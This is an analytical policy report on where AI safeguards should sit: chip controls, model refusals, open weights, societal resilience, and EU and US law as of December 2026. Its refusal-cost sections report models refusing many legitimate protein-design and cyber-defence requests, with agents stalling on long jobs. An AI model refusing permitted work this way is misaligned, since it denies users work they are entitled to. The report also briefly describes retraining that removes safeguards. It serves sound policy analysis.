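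Nvidia was the first to act, announcing on 30 November that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia can impose this requirement because these customers also want its next chips.

A smuggler has no such reason to run the software. A missing signal is useful evidence only if Nvidia knows which chips should be sending one, so the software works best alongside good sales records. The software also reaches small deployers only through the companies that rent them machines.

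### What a chip cannot tell

These chip controls can restrict who computes, where and how much, but they can hardly restrict the purpose, because none of them detects what a person is trying to do. A chip performs the same kinds of multiplication whatever the model is writing. Attestation could accurately show that an honest deployer and a fraudster are running the same approved software.

They also miss small models. In Q4_K_M, the compressed format that nearly half the exposed Ollama hosts used, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 5 gigabytes and fits on many ordinary laptops. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international agreement could exempt consumer graphics chips, and accept that malicious people would probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power. They argue that the system could nevertheless govern the most powerful models, which they consider the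 largest risk to international security.

That is a reasonable defence of chip controls for large models. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need nearly 2 terabytes in the same format, so it would need a server with several expensive chips. A licensing system could keep some people from buying such a server. But renting one for an afternoon is much easier, and distillation can transfer some of a large model's skills to a smaller one that runs at home.

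Small numbers of chips are a weakness even within the proposed system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a manufacturer has secretly altered *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

The sampling has a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if there are 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there are ten. Someone secretly training a powerful model would need many altered chips and so would risk discovery. According to Aarne and Petrie, a few would be enough to break rules about running or fine-tuning models. The sampling therefore protects much better against a rogue developer than against a rogue deployer.

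### Privacy, backdoors and abuse by governments

Companies may not want the US government to know where their computers are. Location verification is fairly easy to defend against this objection, because a timed reply gives only a rough distance and reveals nothing about the customer's data. Attestation can also confirm what software is running without disclosing the documents it processes. This defence gets weaker as the rules become more detailed, because enforcing a rule about how people use a model would require someone or something to read their requests.

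A control built into every chip may also contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention longstanding suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. To guard against this, they suggest open designs and an international review in which the designers must justify each choice. Where countries can't agree on a design, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. In their illustration, duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

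This is a good answer for software and chip logic, which experts can check after the fact. Aarne and Petrie concede that physical enclosures are harder to verify and that existing ones may not be strong enough. Opponents who own a chip can spend months attacking it in their own laboratory, but they can't do the same to a filter on a provider's server.

Licences create another security problem because legitimate users, such as hospitals, would depend on the issuer to keep their computers running. If criminals took the issuer's servers offline, chips everywhere might stop working as their licences ran out. Longer licences would give the issuer more time to recover but would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

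The most serious objection is that governments could abuse the controls. A government that issues licences could cut off a rival country or a newspaper it disliked. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that flaws in a licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. Their proposals include requiring several parties to approve new rules, making updates expire, and keeping a baseline set of rules that serves as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights.

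Those protections would apply only if countries negotiated them. A single government that required licences on exported chips could omit them all, and foreign buyers would have to trust that government. Location verification without a shut-off function is much easier to accept, since abusing it would reveal where some chips are but wouldn't stop anyone's work.

### Scores on NIOSH's five properties

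| Property | Software defaults and isolation | Cloud identity checks and reporting | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the original design | Yes, if the maker includes them before release | No, added to the service | Yes for new chips, mostly no for those already sold |
| Stops the hazard at its source | Partly, by confining the agent and keeping strangers out | No, the provider rarely sees the harmful use | Partly for large-scale computing, no for harmful purposes |
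| Prevents users from modifying it | No | Yes, though some can use false identities or go elsewhere | Mostly, if the tamper protection holds |
| Needs minimal action from the user | Yes at first, but the user must install updates | Yes, after the identity check | Yes for location checks, less so for licences that need renewal |
| Doesn't get in the way of the job | Mostly, except for remote access and tasks that need wide permissions | Mostly, apart from delays and mistaken refusals | Mostly for location checks, but an expired licence would stop honest work |

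Chip controls would also be the slowest to take effect. A framework maker can ship a safer default with the next download, but a new chip design takes years, and older chips stay in use. Aarne and Petrie expect that an agreement would also have to register and manage existing chips, because people could otherwise build powerful clusters from chips without a guarantee processor.

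## Which safeguards depend on knowing how the model is used?

Chip controls can't detect what a person is trying to do, and critics of upstream safeguards argue that a model usually can't either. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument most fully in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. If they are right, developers misdirect much of their safety effort.

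### The argument, premise by premise

The essay's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most outputs are harmless or harmful depending on what somebody does with them.
2. The model lacks that information, because a person who intends harm can leave it out of the request.
3. A safeguard inside the model must therefore treat an honest request and a malicious one alike if the wording is the same.
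4. Refusing both would cost honest users too much.
5. So the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers put its output to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to the first premise, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. The second premise is also weaker for whole accounts than for single requests, because a provider can look back over hundreds of requests and sometimes match them to an attack that has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model and count it as a possible advantage of hosted models.

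One could try to overcome the second premise by giving the model more information, such as the user's search history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks a basic security rule that software should get no more access than it needs. It would also expose personal data to theft. An attacker could still split the work into innocent-looking steps that only the attacker's own program would connect.

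The fourth premise is the crux, and it is a claim about quantities. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the requests with a certain wording are malicious. Refusing a malicious request prevents damage worth *H* on average, and refusing an honest one costs *B*. Refusing all of them is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

A safeguard that can't distinguish the two kinds of request may therefore still do more good than harm. *H* includes only the damage that the refusal prevents, so it is small when an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do.

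### An email, a hiring score and a software flaw

The argument also depends on who has the missing information.

| Request | What the developer can know | What the provider can know | What the deployer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive email | How well the model writes such emails | The text, the account and how many similar emails it has requested | Who will receive the email and what its link or attachment does |
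| A score for a job applicant | Average differences between groups in test data | The application and the score | The job, the cut-off, how much weight managers give the score and who gets hired |
| A way to exploit a software flaw | How good the model is at exploiting flaws | The code, the account's history and, after a check, the customer's identity | Whether it owns the software or has permission to test it |

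When a deployer hosts the model, only the deployer sees the requests and answers, and no separate provider can check who is asking.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the phishing email, which may say that a project is due and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. Suppose, using invented figures, that refusing to write such an email costs an honest user $2 of time and prevents only $5 of damage on average when the user is a fraudster, who can easily write it another way. Refusing is then worthwhile only if more than 29% of such requests are malicious. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common AI-assisted fraud is remain limited, but the malicious share of requests for ordinary business emails is surely much lower than 29%.

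The deployer has all the relevant information about the email but may be the fraudster, so the useful defence is on the recipient's side. An email service can examine the link and detect the same message arriving in thousands of inboxes.

With the hiring score, the deployer is usually honest and has information nobody else has. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve for both sexes, but women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation below men's. An employer that rejects only the weakest applicants might pass 84% of men and 79% of women, a ratio of 0.94. With a much higher cut-off, it might pass 6.7% of men and 4.5% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The same model, with the same scores, meets the four-fifths test at the low cut-off and fails it at the high one.

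The developer can't choose the cut-off for every employer, but it can test for the underlying difference in scores, which affects everyone who uses the model. The context argument is therefore no reason to skip testing. Employers also may not act on what they know, as New York's experience with audits suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against classifying all AI used in hiring as high-risk, because the tasks vary so much. Software that turns a scanned application into text needs less scrutiny than software that rejects the applicant.

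The software flaw falls between these two cases. A security team and a criminal may send the same code and ask the same question, and the potential harm is serious. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The deployer knows whether it has permission to test the software and can say so in its request, but a criminal can falsely claim to have permission.

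*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model that a request is authorised can make it more likely to refuse. The study used 2,390 legitimate requests from an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements and kept the tasks the same, the 21.8% refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

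The models are old, and the count of refusals includes vague answers. But the problem remains, because anyone can type a claim, which makes it weak evidence. A provider can get better evidence by checking a customer's identity outside the conversation. People who make the argument tend to overlook that this gives the provider some of the context before the conversation starts. Even so, a verified security firm could have a dishonest employee.

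### Where the argument fails

Detailed instructions for making a dangerous pathogen are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2024 they argued that this information was already on the internet, and that the difficult steps were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen. Most questions along the way would concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to guarantee that it never helped someone make a pathogen.

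They are probably right about the ordinary questions. But a safeguard can be worthwhile even if the developer can't be sure it prevents all help, and the developer can treat the most specialised knowledge separately. Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* removed a narrow part of biology with little measurable effect on other subjects. Few people need such details, and a provider can vet those who do.

A model may also help a user more than a search engine does. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialisms. Newer models are more capable, so the public availability of documents is weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2024.

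The inequality also leads to a very different conclusion here. Suppose that refusing an honest researcher costs $10,000, while refusing a malicious request lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by an average of one in a thousand. *H* is then $10 billion, and refusing is worthwhile if more than about one request in a million is malicious. If attackers could get nearly all of the same help elsewhere, so that *H* was a thousand times smaller, the threshold would still be only one in a thousand. These figures are invented too, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot.

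A provider can therefore reasonably act without knowing a user's purpose. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes cases including a system for optimising the properties of toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but it described the people as working scientists and said, "We do not assert that they intended harm", which is much more cautious than the headline. The bans may have disrupted some legitimate research.

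Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop biological attacks when someone tries to buy the materials. Screening purchases is a good defence, but it doesn't have to be the only one. If a safeguard in the model stops nine in ten attempts and screening stops nine in ten of the rest, one in a hundred gets through, compared with one in ten for either measure alone. The two are also unlikely to share a flaw, since a trick that defeats a model's refusals doesn't change the DNA sequence that a supplier checks.

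*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to the original essay, argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Choosing the best place takes judgement, and blanket statements for or against safeguards in the model don't help. The pathogen example supports this position.

### The cost of wrongful refusals

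Refusals that protect the public can also slow people doing useful work. To measure this in biology, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three requests about designing or analysing proteins. Within each set, the task stays the same but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a serious pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026, they sent each request five times to each of 19 models.

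The models refused 20.0% of the requests about human proteins, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 91.5%.

| Model | Refused, human proteins | Refused, most dangerous targets |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6. It did not refuse more requests involving the most dangerous targets, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Refusing all of them may not be desirable, since the requests had a legitimate research purpose and a protein that binds to a toxin could be a step towards a treatment.

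The study has some limits. Weidener and colleagues work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals themselves. They also measured each service as a whole, so the results don't show whether a refusal came from the model or from the service's filters.

Grok's results are encouraging because they suggest that better engineering can prevent many wrongful refusals. But the text in RefusalBench names the toxin or organism, so a safeguard can recognise the danger without knowing the user's purpose. An attacker could have sent the same words as the students in the cyber-defence contest, so better engineering can reduce errors in cases like theirs much less.

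Even a low refusal rate can keep an AI agent from finishing long jobs. If an agent needs 20 answers in a row, has a 5% chance of a refusal each time, and fails the job after one refusal, it finishes only 36% of its jobs. A person could rephrase the question after a refusal, but an agent may stop.

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic expected many false alarms from Claude Fable 5's safeguards but accepted them because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. This reasoning is sound for questions close to weapons, but it gets weaker as a filter extends to school biology, where *H* is tiny and there are many honest users.

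Developers have some commercial reason to reduce wrongful refusals, because customers complain about them. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports in April 2026 of apparently harmless requests being refused. But commercial pressure could also make the filters too weak, because nobody can point to the disaster that a refusal prevented.

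### What restricting open weights would cost

Because developers can't add a reliable filter to downloaded weights, some people would prefer that developers not release the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would harm safety research, since only staff at a few companies would have deep access to leading models. They add that it would reduce competition and leave more products dependent on the same few models, with the same flaws. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

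With open weights, deployers also don't need to trust a provider with their data. But ekr (2026), in *AI Security Policy*, points out that a local model can still behave maliciously if an untrusted developer trained it. The draft therefore recommends that trusted developers supply both hosted and open-weight models.

These are good reasons to have capable open-weight models, but most of them don't require every model to include every dangerous skill. A university can study a model's reasoning, and a hospital can keep its records private, even if the model has no knowledge of weaponising viruses. Hacking is harder to leave out, as Moonshot found, because it overlaps so much with programming. Even Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which opposes the campaign against open weights, calls an open model at Mythos's level a more nuanced case than earlier scares.

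Restrictions may not last long. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that they can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They think restrictions can give defenders at most a few months, which defenders should use to prepare. Their essay replies to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson doubts that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. By their account, he argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers didn't foresee, and that this justifies unusually strong government powers.

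Their reply is persuasive about permanent restrictions, but even a delay of a few months can matter a lot. They accept that well-run tests before release could give defenders more time. Critics such as the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also dispute their view that advanced AI will spread slowly. If the critics are right, defenders will have less time to adapt, so any delay before a dangerous model reaches the public becomes more valuable.

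### Who decides what the filters block

A company that filters a model for millions of people decides what they can use it for, and may also decide who gets the full version. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it limited access to a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that limited releases, export controls and heavy filters could together concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. It also warns that they could divert money from repairing the weak systems attackers exploit.

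Small organisations are likely to lose the most. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that researchers in small laboratories can't get enterprise access for administrative and financial reasons. A single complaint doesn't show how common this is.

Governments can also misjudge which technologies to restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. A lasting precautionary ban would have done a great deal of damage.

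This objection is much stronger against broad filters than narrow ones. A company gains a lot of power over its customers by deciding who may do security research or ordinary biology, but little by refusing to explain nerve agents. Publishing the rules and allowing appeals would help, but wouldn't make the company accountable to people in countries that had no say in the rules.

### Defences held by those exposed to harm

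Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose societal resilience, which corresponds to protective equipment in the hierarchy of controls. In a later guide to their 2025 essay, they add that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. Some of these defences are closer to engineering controls such as ventilation than to respirators, because a few suppliers can protect almost everyone.

| Defence | Who provides it | What they can check | What others still have to do |
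|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | Makers of operating systems, browsers and other programs | Whether the code has a flaw | Install the update, unless it is automatic |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA to order | Whether a sequence matches a dangerous one | Nothing, if every supplier screens |
| Fraud checks | Email services and banks | Suspicious links, senders and payments | Take warnings seriously |

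None of these suppliers needs to know whether an attacker used a model, or which one, so these defences also work against self-hosted models.

How many companies must adopt a safeguard depends on the harm. If 39 of 40 equally large email services block a fraud, they protect 97.5% of users. If 39 of 40 DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who knows about the fortieth can order there, so the screening may achieve almost nothing. Voluntary fraud checks are therefore useful even if some companies skip them, but DNA screening needs a rule that covers every supplier.

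Software repair has a different weak point, because a repair protects an organisation only once that organisation installs it. AI can help software makers find flaws before attackers do, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that defenders have long used automated tools that search for flaws faster than any human can. They also recommend "bug bounties", rewards for people who report flaws. But they worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. Installing repairs has the same problem as a usage policy, since a very large number of organisations each have to act.

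Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have done little to build resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. Building resilience also shifts costs onto people who gain nothing from the misused model. In their 2024 essay, they argue that developers have a moral obligation to bear some of these costs, but that no legal tool exists to make them do so. If governments don't fund the defences, the case for moving safeguards downstream is much weaker in practice than in theory.

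### When the deployer lacks the context too

The context argument assumes that someone downstream knows how the model is being used, which is a less reliable assumption when AI agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, leaves each deploying organisation to decide whether to deploy a system and which controls to apply, and it also identifies where that organisation's control ends.

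An insurer that processes claims with its own agents can inspect and change all of them. If its agents negotiate with repair garages' agents in a shared marketplace, the insurer no longer controls the whole system. Each agent might follow its own company's rules while the negotiation still goes wrong. The marketplace's operator is then better placed than either company to control the system, because it can set common rules and remove agents that break them.

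On the open internet there may be no operator, and an agent may deal with other agents whose owners nobody can identify. Reid and colleagues conclude that controls in this setting increasingly depend on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. A small deployer can block its agent from dealing with agents whose owners are unknown, but it can't build a system for identifying those owners alone.

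## Whom do current laws hold responsible?

Most AI laws put their heaviest duties on the companies that develop models, which makes sense when nobody can inspect all the users. But many of these laws mainly require documents. Few require a safeguard in the product, and some of those requirements don't apply yet. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

| Law | Who must act | What it mainly requires | Status |
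|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's developer | Documents, plus testing and risk reduction for the largest models | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The system's maker and its deployer | Built-in safeguards and documents from the maker, procedures from the deployer | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | The system's maker, and deployers who set out to make such images | Built-in safeguards where misuse is foreseeable | In force since 2 December |
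| California, New York and Illinois laws | A few large developers | Published safety plans and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | California's in force, the others from January 2027 |
| SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts | Developers of the most advanced models | Testing, with a government power to block release | Not law |
| Product liability | Whoever made the product | Compensation for harm from an unsafe design | Long established in the US, with new EU rules for products marketed after 9 December |

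### How the AI Act divides the duties

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or model and markets it under their own name, and a "deployer" is whoever uses a system in their work. The two gardeners with an app would therefore probably be the provider of a small AI system, although they only rent the model inside it. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they put systems or models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

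Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk, including open-weight models, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act largely lets developers choose the safeguards. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

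People who modify a general-purpose model mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they normally become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Undoing a safeguard takes far less. In *Deep Ignorance*, reversing the data filter took about 300 million tokens of retraining, compared with 550 billion in the original training, or about 1/600 of the threshold. That model was too small for the guidelines to cover, but undoing a larger model's safeguards would probably also fall far below the threshold. A much lower threshold would also cover ordinary fine-tuning.

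The Act comes closest to the hierarchy of controls in its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control whatever remains, and give deployers information and training. ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets out nearly the same order. Deployers have administrative duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, and keeping its logs.

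None of these rules apply yet. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A type of system already on the market when the rules start can stay on sale without complying until its design changes significantly, so providers have a reason to launch early and then put off major improvements.

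A deployer can also become a provider without intending to. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants gives the system a high-risk purpose, so it takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then share documentation, explain known weaknesses and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly stated, for instance in a usage policy, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, a small employer may have to meet the provider's duties without the original provider's help.

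The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applied to every deployer, however small. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The stated reason was the burden on smaller companies, though inspectors could also hardly have checked compliance with the stricter duty.

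For AI-generated images, the Act uses both kinds of control. Providers must add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate, and deployers must label deepfakes. These rules took effect in August 2026, but providers had four more months to comply for systems already on the market. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined image generators before that date, so repeating their study would be a good test of whether a legal duty on providers improves watermarking.

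### The ban on nudification apps

The nudification ban goes further than the rest of the Act by making a missing safeguard the offence. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the ban followed outrage over images people had made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Grok is a general chatbot, so a ban on specialised apps alone would not have covered it.

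The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict that person in sexual activity, unless the person has explicitly consented. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. The consent rule doesn't apply to cartoonish pictures or to edits that expose no more of the person's body, such as changing the background.

A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system whose purpose is to make such material. A provider of a system with a different purpose also breaks it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

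The European Parliament and Council's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. A usage policy alone would rarely be enough, because the safeguards must demonstrably work and keep up with the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may be inadequate by 2028.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A photographer who retouches wedding pictures with a badly protected tool does not break it, even if the tool accidentally produces a nude image. The provider, as the party able to add the missing safeguard, remains responsible for it.

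Applied to some typical cases, the rules probably work like this:

| Case | Who breaks the ban |
|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs | The company, unless the app reliably establishes that the person shown has consented |
| A hosted chatbot makes such images on request and has no filter | The chatbot's provider, and any deployer that uses it for this purpose |
| A business gets past a good filter with a new trick | The business, and the provider too if it doesn't take reasonable steps to correct the flaw |
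| A developer releases an image generator with a filter that anyone can switch off | The developer, since switching off a filter is hardly a significant modification |
| A company retrains an open image model for this purpose and sells access | The company, and perhaps the original developer |
| A teenager makes a nude image of a classmate at home | Nobody, although criminal law may apply |

The ban doesn't cover the teenager because the Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The ban's effect on private misuse therefore depends entirely on the provider's safeguards.

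The text doesn't settle whether the ban covers open weights released on their own. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the Act a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that it has supplied no system. But the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices, and the Omnibus mentions open-source releases when it explains what corrections a provider must make. Legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some open-source releases.

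The other question is whether retraining counts as a significant modification. If "significant" refers to effort, an afternoon of cheap retraining may not qualify, and the original developer would have to build safeguards that survive it. Few open image models could meet that requirement, because explicit pictures for retraining are much easier to collect than training material on bioweapons. If "significant" refers to how much the model changes, retraining may qualify, and developers could comply with safeguards that many people know how to remove. Regulators and courts will have to choose between these readings, and their choice matters more for open-weight developers than anything else in the ban.

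The duty to correct flaws is also weaker for open weights, since the developer can't alter copies that people already have. The Omnibus therefore requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. This is fair to developers but gives victims less protection.

Small providers have less to fear from fines. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and for small companies the lower of the two applies. A small provider with a turnover of €100,000 therefore risks a fine of at most €7,000. Authorities can also order the system off the market, and prosecutors may be able to bring criminal charges. But a withdrawal order may do little to deter an owner who can quickly relaunch the app under another name.

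National authorities are also responsible for small apps. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission supervises AI built into very large online platforms, so Brussels oversees a fairly short list of large companies. National authorities supervise most of the rest, which leaves them with most of the deployers that are too numerous to inspect.

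The digital rights network EDRi also argues, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), that legislators rushed the ban through even though the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. It adds that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. A European company could therefore sell a nudification app abroad, where it would harm people the ban doesn't protect.

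### Three state laws for large developers

American states mainly regulate what large developers publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

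New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and similar duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect that month and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits should be much easier to enforce than New York City's hiring audits, because the law covers few companies and they can't decide for themselves that it doesn't apply to them.

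None of the three laws prescribes a particular safeguard. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required reasonable safeguards and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, developers choose their own safeguards and the state can hold them to that choice, so cautious developers have more to comply with than careless ones. This approach still has some value. A developer that promised a filter couldn't drop it quietly, because California requires developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with their reasons, within 30 days.

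### Federal bills that would block dangerous models

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, but its proposals have become stricter during 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released after Illinois's legislature passed its bill. In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which proposed uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid differing state rules. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that proposed a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws.

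By 4 December there were three main bills, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they leave to the companies:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company uses or releases them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
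- The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which no advanced model could be released without approval. Independent organisations would do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though it has just one Republican backer. According to the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would include civil penalties and emergency powers. The powers would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would take 18 months. That is longer than the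 recent gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, which has been less than a year.

A power to block models would let the government use elimination as a control. The government could block a hosted model at any time, but blocking an open-weight model would work fully only before release.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the same difficulty. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A company can already do this for a model it hosts, but no developer can do it for weights on somebody else's computer. A strict version of the rule would therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of such systems, while a version that exempted downloaded copies would not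 cover the systems that are hardest to control.

### Making developers pay for unsafe designs

Courts can also make a developer pay after somebody gets hurt. In the United States, the usual test for an unsafe design comes from section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that guides judges but doesn't bind them. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A warning generally doesn't excuse a maker that could reasonably have designed the danger out. Guide 51 also puts safe design before warnings, but here a maker that ignores that order can owe damages.

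Who has to pay for a harm can determine whether anyone prevents it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a flaw in a model causes $50 of harm a year at each of 100,000 deployers, or $5 million in total. The developer could fix it for $2 million, while each deployer could protect itself for $200. If deployers pay for the harm, none of them will spend $200 to save $50, and the harm will continue. If the developer pays, it will spend $2 million to save $5 million, and nobody will have to inspect the deployers.

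The same reasoning makes the deployer responsible for some harms. An employer can change the cut-off on a hiring tool at almost no cost, while the developer can't change it. Making the developer pay for harm caused by a badly chosen cut-off would raise its prices without correcting the mistake.

American courts haven't settled whether to treat AI as a product. The older cases concern physical goods, and judges have often treated software as a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only insofar as the claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed. Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended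 actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers.

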